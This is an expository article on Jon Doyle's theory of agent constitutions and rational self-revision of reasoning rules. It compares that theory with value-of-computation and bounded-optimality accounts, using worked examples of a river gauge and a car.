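# Agents that rationally revise their own constitutions: choosing the rules by which one reasons

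## An agent's constitution and the power to change it

An agent's constitution is the set of restrictions that determine which mental states the agent may occupy and which changes of state it may make. The computer scientist Jon Doyle developed this notion at the end of the 1980s, in work that joins artificial intelligence to the economic theory of rational choice. A constitution may come entirely from the agent's designer, or it may include rules that the agent itself can adopt, alter or repeal. An agent with that power must use its current rules of reasoning to choose the rules by which it will reason in future.

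### States and reasoning

Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, describes an agent's history as a sequence of separate states, one for each instant, each consisting of a set of attitudes. These attitudes are beliefs, desires and intentions, and each kind also has a comparative form. An agent may believe that it will rain and judge rain likelier than snow. It may want sunshine and prefer it to rain. It may intend to pack and to drive, and give packing the higher priority. Doyle uses these everyday words as technical terms, so an attitude counts as an intention because of the part it plays in producing action. The theory can therefore describe a fairly simple program without settling whether the program believes anything in the full human sense.

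Reasoning is change of state, and each step is a change of attitudes, such as drawing or withdrawing a conclusion. Withdrawals matter to Doyle because formal deduction does not allow them. Adding premises never invalidates a proof, but a traveller who learns that her train is cancelled gives up the belief that she will arrive by noon, and perhaps the intention to meet someone for lunch. Doyle follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman in separating inference, which is an activity, from implication, which is a relation between propositions. One can use logic to discover that two beliefs conflict, but not to decide which to drop or whether the conflict deserves any thought.

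### Rational choice applied to thinking

In place of logic Doyle proposes an economic standard. An agent reasons rationally when it selects its changes of attitude as a rational agent selects any action, by maximising expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the small example that Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives, an action has one chance in ten of an outcome worth 5 and nine chances in ten of an outcome worth 7:

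0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8

A rational agent takes this action if no alternative has an expected utility above 6.8.

In 1988 Doyle applied this kind of arithmetic to a belief about his own car. Each morning he packs it and starts it without first checking that it works. Let *p* be the probability that the car works, *c* the effort of packing and starting it, and *C* the much greater effort of inspecting the engine, the electrical system and the transmission. On Doyle's figures, assuming that the car works is the better choice whenever *pC* > *c*. If the inspection takes ten times as much effort as packing and starting, he should make the assumption whenever the chance of a working car exceeds one in ten. One chance in ten is poor evidence that a car works. The calculation clearly supports turning the key, but whether saving effort can also justify a belief is disputed. On Doyle's theory, it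 can.

Under the theory, a choice is rational if it is the best one available, even if the agent calculated nothing to make it. Doyle compares such an agent to a traveller who copies a better-informed companion without much thought, and whose choices are rational as long as the companion's are. This matters because nobody could build an agent that calculates everything. It would need probabilities for propositions it had never considered, such as Doyle's example that a gazelle has cancer, and the number of possible chains of inference grows exponentially with their length. A limited agent will have to get much of its rationality from rules that it does not reconsider each time.

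### Restrictions on states

Standard decision theory requires an agent's beliefs and preferences to be consistent and complete, and accepts any that are. In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, Doyle (1989) considers agents with less freedom, whose states cannot contain certain combinations of beliefs, even consistent ones, or must always contain certain others. The restrictions that define the permissible states make up the agent's constitution.

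An agent's constitution determines part of its reasoning. Suppose the constitution requires the agent to hold belief A exactly when it lacks belief B. If the agent holds A and decides to add B, it must also remove A, even though it never intended to. Doyle uses the term "accommodation" for the unintended further changes an agent needs to reach a permissible state after an intended change. These changes happen whether or not they are worth making on that occasion.

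The word "constitution" also has two other uses. In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) use it for the set of attitudes that an agent actually has, which Doyle calls a state. AI developers use it for a written document such as *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and which it uses in training them.

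### The designer's view and the agent's view

From the designer's point of view, a constitution is a fixed description of the states an agent can be in. Doyle likens it to the integrity constraints of a database, the conditions that every version of the database must meet. A payroll database, for instance, might require a salary for every employee, and the clerk who enters the data cannot change that requirement. Likewise, the same set of states is permissible throughout the agent's history.

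From the agent's point of view, a constitution is a set of constraints that it can change at will, in whole or in part. Something the agent does on Monday may change which states are permissible on Tuesday. Doyle wants such changes to be rational by the agent's own purposes, which need not match the designer's. According to Doyle, an artificial agent's preferences can differ from its designer's because the designer made a mistake or deliberately built competing agents, or because the agent modified its preferences in the light of experience.

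Both points of view can apply to one agent. Doyle combines them by treating the rules now in force as a marked subset of the agent's attitudes and having the designer's constitution fix the meaning of every rule the agent could adopt. The agent then decides which rules to hold, but does not control what holding them involves. In the 1988 theory of a single agent, it also does not decide which of its intentions count as rules of this kind.

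Doyle therefore divides a constitution into two parts. The fixed part is chiefly the constitutive logic, which sets the minimum consistency and closure that every state must have. (A set of attitudes is closed when it contains everything that follows from it by that logic.) The constitutive logic can be very weak, and might exclude only states that contain both a statement and its explicit denial. Requiring full logical consistency is impractical because no mechanical procedure can enforce it.

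The variable part consists of laws of thought. A law of thought is a standing rule about the agent's own states, which the agent obeys automatically until it gives the rule up. Doyle also calls it a constitutive intention, and in his 1988 account it differs from other intentions in several ways. It is about the agent's own mental structure, whereas most intentions are about the world. It stays in force after the agent has carried it out, and carrying it out takes no thought. Pascal's resolve to believe in God, made because belief was the better bet, lacks the last two features because it aims at a single result that takes work to achieve. Laws of thought are Doyle's formal version of the more general idea of a reasoning rule, which is any rule that governs how an agent forms or changes attitudes.

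"Laws of thought" is an old name for the principles of logic, which are supposedly the same for every thinker. Doyle uses the phrase for rules that can differ from one agent to another. He observes that the step from "today is Tuesday" to "tomorrow is Wednesday" is more obvious to most people than most truths of logic are, and that common-sense rules of this kind differ between cultures. An agent starts with some laws and later adopts others, which may amend the ones it started with. A state is legal if it obeys the constitutive logic and every law of thought that it contains.

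### An agent that relies on source K

An agent might get much of its information from a source K and hold the law that it must accept what K reports unless it has recorded a fault in K. This law has the form that Doyle writes as "A without B gives c", which means that if the agent's state contains all the attitudes in A and none of those in B, it must also contain c. Here A contains the record of a report from K, B contains the record of a fault in K, and c is the belief that the report is true. The law stands for a family of such rules, one for each report K could make.

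Suppose K is a river gauge. On Monday it reports that the river is below flood level, and the agent records the report. The agent's state contains the law and no record of a fault, so it must also contain the belief that the river is below flood level. The agent acquires this belief by accommodation, without weighing the report or considering how reliable gauges are. On Wednesday the agent discovers that the gauge is cracked and records a fault, and from then on the law no longer requires it to accept anything from K. Throughout, the agent can choose whether to consult K and how much effort to spend looking for faults.

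On Friday someone repairs the gauge, and the agent deletes its record of the fault, intending only to update its notes on K. If it also keeps the law and the stored reports, it must now believe all the reports, including what the cracked gauge reported on Thursday. The law as it stands does not distinguish between a source that is sound now and one that was sound when it made the report.

At this point the agent may keep the law, perhaps because faults are rare and old reports seldom matter. It may amend the law to accept a report unless K was faulty at the time of reporting. Or it may repeal the law and decide for each report whether to believe K. If the designer had made the law permanent, the agent could only keep it. The agent could still work around the trouble by leaving the fault on record or erasing Thursday's report, but either would make its records false or incomplete.

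### Doyle's claim and its setting

Researchers in artificial intelligence in the 1980s mostly attributed limited rationality to a shortage of computing resources. The economist Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1955 that real agents lack the information and computing power that ideal rationality demands. This led to theories of resource-bounded reasoning, in which a system derives only some of the consequences of its beliefs before it acts. On this view, controlling reasoning rationally meant allocating effort sensibly among possible inferences, and an ideally rational agent was one with unlimited resources. Doyle accepts this as partly true but objects that a constitution restricts an agent however large its resources are. Even with unlimited time and memory, the agent that relies on K must still believe Thursday's report for as long as the law stands.

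Doyle thought that actual programs fell well short even of sensible allocation. Many stopped deducing after an arbitrary number of steps, whatever the subject, and he complained in 1988 that they therefore missed obvious inferences haphazardly. Programs also relied heavily on default assumptions, and their designers had usually judged which guesses were worth making and written those judgements into rules that the programs followed. Some researchers had begun to build systems that reason about their own reasoning. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) had described a program that could reason about itself using descriptions of itself in a single language. But Doyle thought that the field had concentrated on what such systems know and had largely neglected what it is rational for them to do with that knowledge.

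Doyle claimed in 1989 that if agents can specify or modify their own constitutions, rational control of reasoning includes rationally emending the constitution as well as rationally choosing the steps of reasoning. Emending means adopting, altering or repealing a part of one's own constitution. His reason is that restrictions have advantages as well as drawbacks. They can steer an agent away from useless activity and protect its long-term interests from choices that look best at the moment, as the ropes protected Ulysses from the Sirens. The law about K saves the agent the work of assessing every report, but it leads to some errors whenever K has an unnoticed fault. As the gauge ages, this trade-off may get worse. An agent that can choose only its steps of reasoning might then inspect the gauge more often, whereas one that can also choose its laws might replace the law.

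The claim adds something, even though a theory of rational steps should already cover adopting a law of thought. Such a law is an intention, so adopting one is a change of attitudes, and Doyle uses the same notion of rationality for this as for other steps. But an emendation differs from most steps because it alters which later states are legal and which beliefs will come and go without any decision. Its value therefore depends on a long run of future reasoning that the agent can foresee only dimly. If the control of reasoning consisted only of repeated choices between lines of inference, the agent would never consider its habits, which Doyle thinks the usual conception neglects.

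Doyle says much less about how the agent should choose. His 1989 paper gives a formal account of what a constitution is, but no procedure for comparing constitutions. The 1988 report defines orderings of agents by the strength of their constitutions and by their degree of rationality, but he presents these as first steps and does not use them to compare designs overall.

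## How adopted rules determine an agent's permissible states

Doyle starts his formal account of a constitution with a set D, which contains every attitude the agent could hold. A state is a subset of D, so if D has n members, there are 2ⁿ candidate states.

Four attitudes are enough to describe the agent that relies on the river gauge K:

- *r*, the record of K's report that the river is below flood level
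- *f*, the record of a fault in K
- *p*, the belief that the river is below flood level
- *L*, the law that the agent must hold *p* if it holds *r* and lacks *f*

These give sixteen subsets, from the empty state to the state that contains all four.

### The fixed logic

Doyle bases the constitutive logic on information systems, which the logician Dana Scott introduced in a 1982 publication to describe the types of data that programs handle. An information system consists of a set of data objects, a collection of finite sets of these objects that count as consistent, and an entailment relation. Each data object partially describes something, like one completed box on a form. In Doyle's use, the data objects are the attitudes in D, and together they describe a state of the agent.

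Consistency and entailment can be defined in almost any way that obeys a few axioms. Every subset of a consistent set is consistent, and so is every single attitude. A consistent set entails each of its members and stays consistent when anything it entails is added. If a set Y entails every member of a set X, and X entails z, then Y entails z. The constitutive logic requires every state of the agent to be consistent and closed under entailment.

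Ordinary logic satisfies these axioms, but so do much weaker systems. In the weakest, every set is consistent and entails only its own members. Doyle (1994), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, uses this trivial logic to model an agent that cannot reject an inconsistency or draw an inference automatically. The trivial logic suits the gauge example because it permits all sixteen subsets, so any restriction must come from *L*.

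A designer can also use the logic to give the agent attitudes that it can never lose. If the empty set entails x, every closed set contains x. Then x is formally a tautology, but it may be a substantial opinion or even a law.

### The meaning of a law

Doyle defines the meaning of a law as the set of states that comply with it. The meaning of an attitude that is not a law, such as *p*, is the set of all sixteen subsets, so holding it restricts nothing. Doyle calls an information system with such an assignment of meanings a satisfaction system. A state is satisfying if it complies with every law it contains, even if it violates laws it does not contain. A satisfying state is legal if it is also closed and consistent.

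Doyle calls laws of the form "A without B gives c", such as *L*, simple reasons. The meaning of a simple reason is the set

{S ⊆ D : if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then c ∈ S}.

For *L*, A is {*r*}, B is {*f*} and c is *p*. Checking whether a state complies with *L* requires looking at only these three attitudes, however many others the state contains.

Simple reasons descend from the reason maintenance system, a program that Doyle devised in 1976. The program labelled each item in its memory "in" or "out" of the current state, and it stored the reasons for each item in the same "A without B gives c" form. The stability principle required an item to be "in" if and only if at least one of its reasons applied. The groundedness principle required every item that was "in" to have a noncircular argument, so two beliefs could not both be "in" solely because each supported the other.

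A satisfaction system reproduces only half of the stability principle. If a reason applies, its conclusion must be present, but a conclusion may also be present when no reason for it applies. The gauge agent may therefore believe *p* without any report from K.

### Sixteen states

The eight of the sixteen subsets that lack *L* are all legal. Of the eight that contain *L*, only {*L*, *r*} violates it, because the agent has the report and no record of a fault but does not believe the report. Fifteen states are therefore legal.

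Now let the agent start in {*L*} and record K's report. If it changed nothing else it would be in {*L*, *r*}, so it must make some further change. Seven legal states contain *r*:

| Legal state containing *r* | Change besides adding *r* |
|---|---|
| {*L*, *r*, *p*} | add *p* |
| {*L*, *r*, *f*} | add *f* |
| {*r*} | drop *L* |
| {*L*, *r*, *f*, *p*} | add *f* and *p* |
| {*r*, *p*} | drop *L*, add *p* |
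| {*r*, *f*} | drop *L*, add *f* |
| {*r*, *f*, *p*} | drop *L*, add *f* and *p* |

Doyle calls an accommodation conservative if it keeps as much of the old state as possible. One way to compare changes is by set inclusion, where one change is smaller than another if the second alters everything the first does and more. By this test, adding *p*, adding *f* and dropping *L* are all minimal, and each of the other four changes includes at least one of them. Counting the altered attitudes, a method Doyle takes from Harman, also leaves these three tied.

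The tied changes are very different in practice. An agent that adds *p* obeys the law, one that adds *f* records a fault that nobody has found, and one that drops *L* repeals the law to avoid believing one report. Minimal change does not guarantee that an agent under *L* will come to believe what K reports, because it does not require the agent to keep the law or prevent it from inventing faults.

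Part of the trouble is that Doyle defines a law's meaning by which subsets comply with it. A subset fails to comply with *L* exactly when it contains *r* and lacks both *f* and *p*. The same subsets fail to comply with "*r* without *p* gives *f*". So "believe K's report unless a fault is on record" and "record a fault in K unless you believe its report" have the same meaning, although they are clearly different instructions. Doyle showed in 1994 that, among simple reasons that restrict anything, this ambiguity arises only for those with a single conclusion and at least one exception, which is the form most everyday defaults take.

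He removed the ambiguity by building a preference into each simple reason. Among the states that comply with the reason and contain all of A, the preference ranks those with nothing from B above those with something from B. For *L*, this puts {*L*, *r*, *p*} above {*L*, *r*, *f*}, so believing the report ranks above inventing a fault. But the preference does not rank {*r*}, which contains the report without the belief and so does not comply with *L*. Whether the agent obeys the law or repeals it still depends on its wider preferences among states.

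### Entrenching the law

A designer can prevent repeal by making the empty set entail *L*. This makes the eight states without *L* illegal and leaves seven legal states. When the agent in {*L*} records the report, it can move only to {*L*, *r*, *p*}, {*L*, *r*, *f*} or {*L*, *r*, *f*, *p*}. Adding *p* and adding *f* are both still minimal changes. Entrenchment thus stops the agent from dropping the law but does not make it believe the report. Doyle's preference against exceptions would do that, and so would a rule that only an inspection can add *f*.

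The entrenchment has to come from the fixed part of the constitution. The empty state contains no laws and therefore breaks none, so Doyle concludes that laws alone can never force an agent to hold any attitude. He also proves that this is the only limit on which collections of states laws can specify, provided that any attitude can act as a law. For any collection that includes the empty state, every attitude can be defined as a law requiring the agent's state to belong to that collection. The states that satisfy their own laws are then exactly the ones in the collection. The construction is clumsy because each attitude contains the entire constitution, and complying with it may require checking the whole state.

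### Reasoning as a by-product of legality

If the designer has entrenched *L* and only inspections can add *f*, then when the agent in {*L*} records the report, the only minimal change left is to add *p*. In effect the agent has drawn a conclusion, although the theory has no separate mechanism for doing so. Doyle treats automatic reasoning as accommodation of this kind. The designer's choice of legal states therefore also determines how much the agent will infer without deciding to.

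Doyle calls one constitution stronger than another if its logic is at least as demanding and each of its laws excludes at least as much. Every state that is legal under the stronger constitution is then also legal under the weaker one. A program would still need a procedure for finding a legal state, but Doyle leaves implementation aside.

A state can be legal even if the agent has lost its reason for a conclusion in it. Suppose the agent is in {*L*, *r*, *p*} when it finds that the gauge is cracked, and it adds *f*. The result, {*L*, *r*, *f*, *p*}, is legal, so the smallest change keeps *p*. The agent still believes that the river is below flood level, although its only evidence is the report of a gauge it knows to be cracked.

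The reason maintenance system would have put the belief *p* out under the stability principle, because no reason for *p* would apply once *f* was in. To get the same result in his formal theory, Doyle adds further restrictions that express the groundedness principle and the other half of the stability principle.

Another simple reason would not help, because simple reasons can require an attitude to be present but can never exclude one. Doyle proves that if D contains only simple reasons, counting attitudes that restrict nothing as trivial ones, then the state that contains all of D is satisfying. His more general reasons can exclude attitudes, because they also list attitudes that the agent must lack. The agent could use one to adopt the law that it must not hold *p* while it holds *f*, but this would also stop it from believing *p* on the evidence of a second, working gauge.

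### Why defaults are not deductions

*L* is a default, meaning that its conclusion holds unless something defeats it. Doyle observes that a designer can put rules without exceptions in the constitutive logic's entailment relation, with no need for laws of thought, but cannot do the same with defaults like *L*.

Two of the sixteen states are enough to prove the failure. {*L*, *r*, *f*} and {*L*, *r*, *p*} are both legal, and their overlap is {*L*, *r*}. In any information system, the overlap of two closed and consistent sets is also closed and consistent. A logic that permits both states must therefore permit {*L*, *r*}, the one state that *L* is supposed to exclude.

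This also settles a question that Doyle left open in 1988. He asked whether some information system could always reproduce an agent's legal states, either as all of the system's closed and consistent sets or as only the largest ones. The overlap argument shows that the fifteen states cannot be all of a system's closed and consistent sets. They cannot be only the largest ones either, because they include both {*r*} and its subset, the empty state. In 1994 Doyle gave another example of laws that no logic can match, but he still had no complete account of how laws and logics differ in expressive power.

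The logical approach still fails if we give the agent an explicit attitude *n*, meaning "K has no fault on record", and let *L*, *r* and *n* together entail *p*. That entailment is ordinary, but every state must then contain either *f* or *n*, and the logic cannot ensure this. As before, if it permits a state with only *f* and a state with only *n*, it also permits their intersection, the empty state, which contains neither.

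Doyle and Drew McDermott had developed a different logical treatment, nonmonotonic logic, in 1978. In that logic, *L* would become roughly "if *r*, and if it is consistent to suppose that K has no fault on record, then *p*". By 1994 Doyle accepted much of the blame for the misleading formalisations that followed. Looking for *f* in a state is trivial, but testing consistency may be very slow or impossible. Programs make assumptions largely to save time, and requiring such a test can defeat that purpose.

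The quick check also has a drawback, because the agent may hold several beliefs that together imply a fault in K without having worked this out or recorded *f*. A consistency test that used all those beliefs could block *p*, but under *L* the agent accepts the report.

Defaults can also conflict. *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (Doyle 1989) uses the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. An agent holds one default by which Quakers are pacifists and another by which Republicans are not. If the agent concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, this conclusion is an exception that blocks the default about Republicans. If it concludes that he was not, it blocks the default about Quakers. Either way, the resulting state complies with both defaults. Doyle points out that entailment, in contrast, always gives a single set of conclusions. He suggests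 choosing among the incompatible sets that defaults allow by how useful the agent expects them to be.

Moreover, many defaults do not concern beliefs. One of Doyle's examples is a person who will be happy with the fruit salad as long as it has no grapefruit. That is a rule about what to want, so testing beliefs for consistency is irrelevant to it.

### Laws about changes

Laws such as *L* restrict single states. Doyle also allows laws that restrict the move from one state to the next. These include the production rules used in 1980s expert systems, which specify what to add to memory and what to delete when a condition holds. A change of state must comply with every such law in the state the agent is leaving.

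Suppose that the agent replaces *L* with a law *M*, which requires the next state to contain *p* if the present state contains *r* and lacks *f*. In {*M*} the agent records the report and moves to {*M*, *r*}, which is legal and needs no accommodation. *M* now applies, so the next state must contain *p*, and the smallest change takes the agent to {*M*, *r*, *p*}. The agent could not avoid *p* by repealing *M* in the same step, because *M* was in the state it left. An agent that follows minimal change will therefore obey *M*, although *M* is not entrenched.

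The resulting delay can lead the agent into error. If an inspection reveals the crack just as the agent leaves {*M*, *r*}, the agent must add *p* along with *f*, because *M* depends only on the earlier state. Laws about changes can also halt the agent. Suppose that another law requires it to lack *p* at the next moment whenever a second gauge indicates a flood. If both laws apply at once, no next state complies with both. Doyle would let the agent set priorities that postpone one of them, but he concedes that this may amount to abandoning the postponed law, since its condition may no longer hold at the next moment.

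### What makes a law binding

In Doyle's informal description, the agent obeys a law of thought *L* automatically until it gives *L* up. The formal definition of a legal state is weaker, because it rules out only states in which the agent holds *L* while breaking it. It does not distinguish deciding to repeal *L* from losing *L* as a side effect of recording a report. Under this definition, an agent that dropped each law as soon as it became inconvenient would never be in an illegal state.

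Something other than the law's meaning must therefore make it binding. The designer can entrench the law, or the agent can hold another law that governs changes to this one, and perhaps to its other laws as well. Otherwise, the law binds the agent only if the agent prefers keeping it to dropping it.

In the reason maintenance system, the program's design made reasons binding. The system treated the stored reasons as fixed input and computed the labels from them, so relabelling could not remove a reason. In a 1983 monograph, Doyle introduced simple reasons, which belong to the states they restrict and can be conclusions as well as rules. An agent can therefore adopt and repeal its own laws, but the design no longer guarantees that it will obey them.

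Doyle sees a resemblance between legal states and what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles agree with their other attitudes. In Rawls's method, a person can resolve a conflict between a principle and a judgement by revising either one. The choice between adding *p* and dropping *L* has the same structure. But legality is a much weaker condition than reflective equilibrium. The empty state is legal, and so is {*L*, *r*, *f*} when the agent has made up the fault. Principles and attitudes don't conflict in these states, but there is also no sign that the agent has reflected on either.

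### Propositions without a past or future

For simplicity, Doyle treats a proposition as a set of momentary situations, each made up of a state of the agent and a state of its environment. He says a proper treatment would use sets of whole histories, because memories, expectations and intentions concern other times. Momentary situations are enough for *L*, which an observer can check against a single state. They work less well for laws about changes, because the meaning of *M* relates one state to the next. Doyle acknowledges that stating such laws precisely requires histories.

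The simplification also limits how the agent could amend *L* to allow for faults at the time of a report, because a law about single states can depend only on the agent's current attitudes. The agent would have to keep dated records, with one attitude for a fault on Thursday and another for a fault on Friday, and the amended law would be only as reliable as those records.

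## Choosing a rule compared with choosing a step of reasoning

The agent that relies on gauge K can respond to a doubtful report by thinking about it or by changing the law that makes the agent accept such reports. Researchers have a well-developed theory of when a particular step of reasoning is worth the effort. If that theory already covers changes of law, Doyle's proposal adds little.

### The value of one more computation

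The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treat a computation as an action that pays off through the external action the agent takes afterwards. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in that external action, minus the cost of computing. In its simplest form, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies to language models, the value of computation *c* to an agent with beliefs *b* is

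VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max U(*a* | *b*′)] − max U(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here U(*a* | *b*) is the expected utility of the external action *a* under beliefs *b*, and each maximum is over the available actions. The agent will have beliefs *b*′ after computing, and E averages over the possible *b*′.

Suppose that the agent's best option so far, A, has an expected utility of 6.8, and that a rival option, B, looks worth 6. For 0.2 the agent can perform a calculation that has one chance in four of raising its estimate of B to 9 and three chances in four of lowering it to 5. It would switch to B if the estimate rose and otherwise stay with A, so it can expect

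¼ × 9 + ¾ × 6.8 = 7.35

The calculation raises the expected value of the agent's choice from 6.8 to 7.35, a gain of 0.55, or 0.35 after subtracting 0.2 for the resources it uses. Another calculation might only be able to move the estimate of B to 5.5 or 6.5. It would bring no benefit, however few resources it used, because the agent would choose A either way. An agent that follows the theory performs the computation with the highest net value, and stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive net value.

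The simple form assumes that the agent will act immediately after the computation, so it can miss the value of calculations that are useful only together. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the improvement from performing *c* and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

Agents can rarely work that out, so Russell and Wefald used shortcuts, which Doyle described in his 1992 survey. A chess program always has a default move ready, and it searches further only if it expects to find a better one. To estimate the gain quickly, Russell and Wefald assumed that the program would take at most one more search step, and that a step would change its estimate of at most one move. Hansson and Mayer reported in 1989 that assuming a single further step could make the search worse than a random one.

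Later researchers kept the theory and looked for better approximations. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that some metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, can still be better than doing none or trying to do it optimally. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) also weighs benefits against time, but for software agents that operate graphical interfaces, which must spend time collecting evidence and verifying results as well.

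*Learning to select computations* describes the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. The model specifies the beliefs the agent can have, the computations it can perform, how they change its beliefs, and the penalties and rewards they bring. The agent chooses among the computations but takes the rest of the model as given.

### Choosing strategies and programs

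An agent can also choose between complete methods of reaching a decision. Doyle imagines an agent that can either flip a coin or calculate the rational choice. It should calculate if it has unlimited time, but flip the coin if the calculation would finish after the deadline and a late answer is as bad as a wrong one.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman generalise this comparison in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989). They evaluate an allocation of computing resources by the expected net change in the agent's overall utility, which depends on both the quality of the result and the resources the inference uses. Choosing a method also takes time, so Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), count the time spent on executing a solution, on metareasoning, and on deciding how much metareasoning to do.

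An agent that picks the best strategy for one problem has to choose again for the next. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue against applying a standard to each decision separately. Finding the best deliberation for a decision is often harder than the decision itself, but under such a standard it is hard to see how an agent could justify anything less than the best deliberation. They propose judging the program that generates all of the agent's deliberations, because the program is what a designer controls.

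Russell and Subramanian call their standard bounded optimality. Take a machine and a set of environments, each with a probability. A program's value is the expected utility of running it on the machine in these environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher value. Perfect rationality may require behaviour that no program can produce in time, but only finitely many programs fit on a machine, so at least one of them must be best. Their example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. At least one of the programs that fit in it must have the best expected score against human chess grandmasters under tournament rules, although Russell and Subramanian cannot say which.

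The best program can be found for simpler tasks. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline comes at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has. Running the procedures in that order is worth 0.25 on average. Running only the slowest is worth 0.21, because it finishes in time in just three cases out of ten. If the deadline were always ten seconds, running only the slowest would be the best choice, so a program's value depends on the whole range of cases in which it will run.

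Bounded optimality and emendation both concern choices that govern many later decisions. Russell and Subramanian compare their proposal to the move in moral philosophy from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies. They add that philosophers made this move because of conflicts between individual and social rationality, not because right acts are hard to compute. In their theory, the designer selects the program using a utility function that the agent need not represent, whereas Doyle's agent has to choose its own laws using its present beliefs and preferences. Choosing also takes time that the agent could have used for something else.

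### A thousand mornings with Doyle's car

Doyle's example of the car shows where the choice of a rule and the choice of a step come apart. With *c* and *C* again for the efforts of starting and checking the car, and *b* for the benefit of a working one, he assigns these utilities:

| | Car works | Car does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it works | *b* − *c* | −*c* − *C* |
| Check first | *b* − *C* | −*C* |

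If the car works with probability *p*, assuming that it works has an expected utility of *pb* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and checking has an expected utility of *pb* − *C*. The difference is *pC* − *c*, so assuming is better when *pC* > *c*, which is Doyle's condition.

The table leaves out the effort of packing and starting the car after a check finds nothing wrong. Including it changes the condition to *pC* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If checking takes ten times as much effort as packing and starting, the chance that the car works then has to exceed one in eleven, instead of one in ten.

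Doyle observes that an agent can do this calculation when it needs the information, or do it in advance and store the result as a default rule. He gives no figures for the difference, so the following ones are invented for illustration. Let *p* be 0.99, *C* be 10 and *c* be 1, and let the driver face 1,000 mornings, on ten of which the car does not work. A driver with perfect foresight would check the car on those ten mornings and simply start it on the others. Other policies cost more than this, either in thinking or in mistakes:

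| Policy | Thinking | Mistakes | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the car every morning | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Deliberate perfectly every morning, at 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Judge every morning, at 0.05, that deliberation is not worthwhile | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Adopt the rule of assuming that the car works, once, for 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The mistakes in the first row are 990 needless checks. In the last two rows they are ten wasted efforts at packing and starting.

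On any single morning, calculating the value of computation leads the driver to the right decision, which is not to deliberate. Perfect deliberation has one chance in a hundred of saving an effort of 1, so its expected benefit is 0.01, but it takes an effort of 0.5. The calculation itself takes an effort of 0.05, five times the most that any thought about the car could be expected to save that morning. With a rule, the driver doesn't have to repeat the calculation each morning.

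The rule costs 5 to adopt and saves 0.05 a morning, so it is better than judging each morning only if the driver uses it for more than 100 mornings. A driver who plans to sell the car after 50 mornings would do better to judge each morning. The comparison also assumes that the driver who judges each morning forgets the previous day's verdict. If he remembered it and acted on it without further thought, he would have something close to a rule.

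### What adopting a rule changes

When the driver adopts the rule, he decides what to do on mornings he knows nothing about. He has no opinion on whether the car will start on the 700th morning, only an estimate of how often it starts. The rule also applies to circumstances he never considered, such as the morning after someone borrowed the car. He therefore has to choose its scope carefully, or in Doyle's terms, choose the right population of cases, because different defaults suit different populations. Suppose that all ten failures occur on the twelve coldest mornings. If the driver adopts a rule with an exception for those mornings and deliberates perfectly on them, he loses 5 by adopting the rule and 6 by deliberating. The total of 11 is less than the 15 he loses under the rule without exceptions, provided that writing and checking the exception takes almost no effort.

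With a rule, an agent also doesn't have to decide whether to deliberate. Doyle gives the example of a soldier who dives to the ground when he hears the whistle of a shell. Diving usually does little harm, and stopping to decide whether the shell is dangerous may kill him. Even deciding whether to think about the danger would take time. For the same reason, Doyle describes a constitution as a lower bound on rationality, meaning the rationality an agent has without using time or attention. He contrasts novices, who must perform every step consciously and keep track of where they are, with experts, for whom most of the reasoning is automatic. A novice with good instructions may reach the same conclusions as an expert, but with much more time and attention.

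Some of this affects only speed. Furcy (1999), in a summary of Russell and Wefald's book, describes how compilation lets an agent make the same decisions faster. The rule about the car, by contrast, leads to the wrong action on ten mornings when perfect deliberation would have led to the right one. An agent that adopts the rule accepts those mistakes so that it doesn't have to deliberate.

Laws of thought can also change which steps are possible. Under the law about K, with entrenchment and with only inspections adding fault records, the agent cannot record a report while suspending judgement about it. Since that step is not an option, the agent never considers it when calculating the value of computation. Other steps happen automatically, so the agent does not evaluate them either. In the Markov decision process, the agent chooses a step from the available computations, and an emendation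 changes which computations are available and what follows from them.

Finally, a law can affect how the agent evaluates later steps, including reconsidering the law itself. Suppose K also reports that it has passed its self-tests. An agent that must accept what K reports will believe that K is working, and so will expect little benefit from inspecting it. Before adopting the law, the same agent might have thought an inspection worthwhile. Any change of belief can alter later evaluations, but the law does this with every report, without the agent deciding that it should.

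In 1992 Doyle listed several proposals for justifying default rules as "compiled" rational decisions. Matthew Ginsberg had gone furthest, by deriving conditions under which defaults reduce the effort of planning. But Doyle found little work directly on agents that formulate and adopt such rules themselves. He thought methods for choosing which patterns of reasoning to turn into laws of thought would be valuable, and expected them to resemble methods for choosing what to remember and which contingencies to plan for.

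### Limits that remain with unlimited resources

Doyle argues for studying constitutions separately partly because, he claims, they limit an agent whatever its resources. This is true in one sense. However much time an agent has, it can choose its next state only from the legal ones, and the best of these may be worse than the best state overall. Doyle accepts that this restriction breaks no axiom of decision theory, because the axioms do not require every consistent and complete set of beliefs and preferences to be possible. But he thinks it violates the spirit of the theory, because decision theorists usually presume that every such set is possible.

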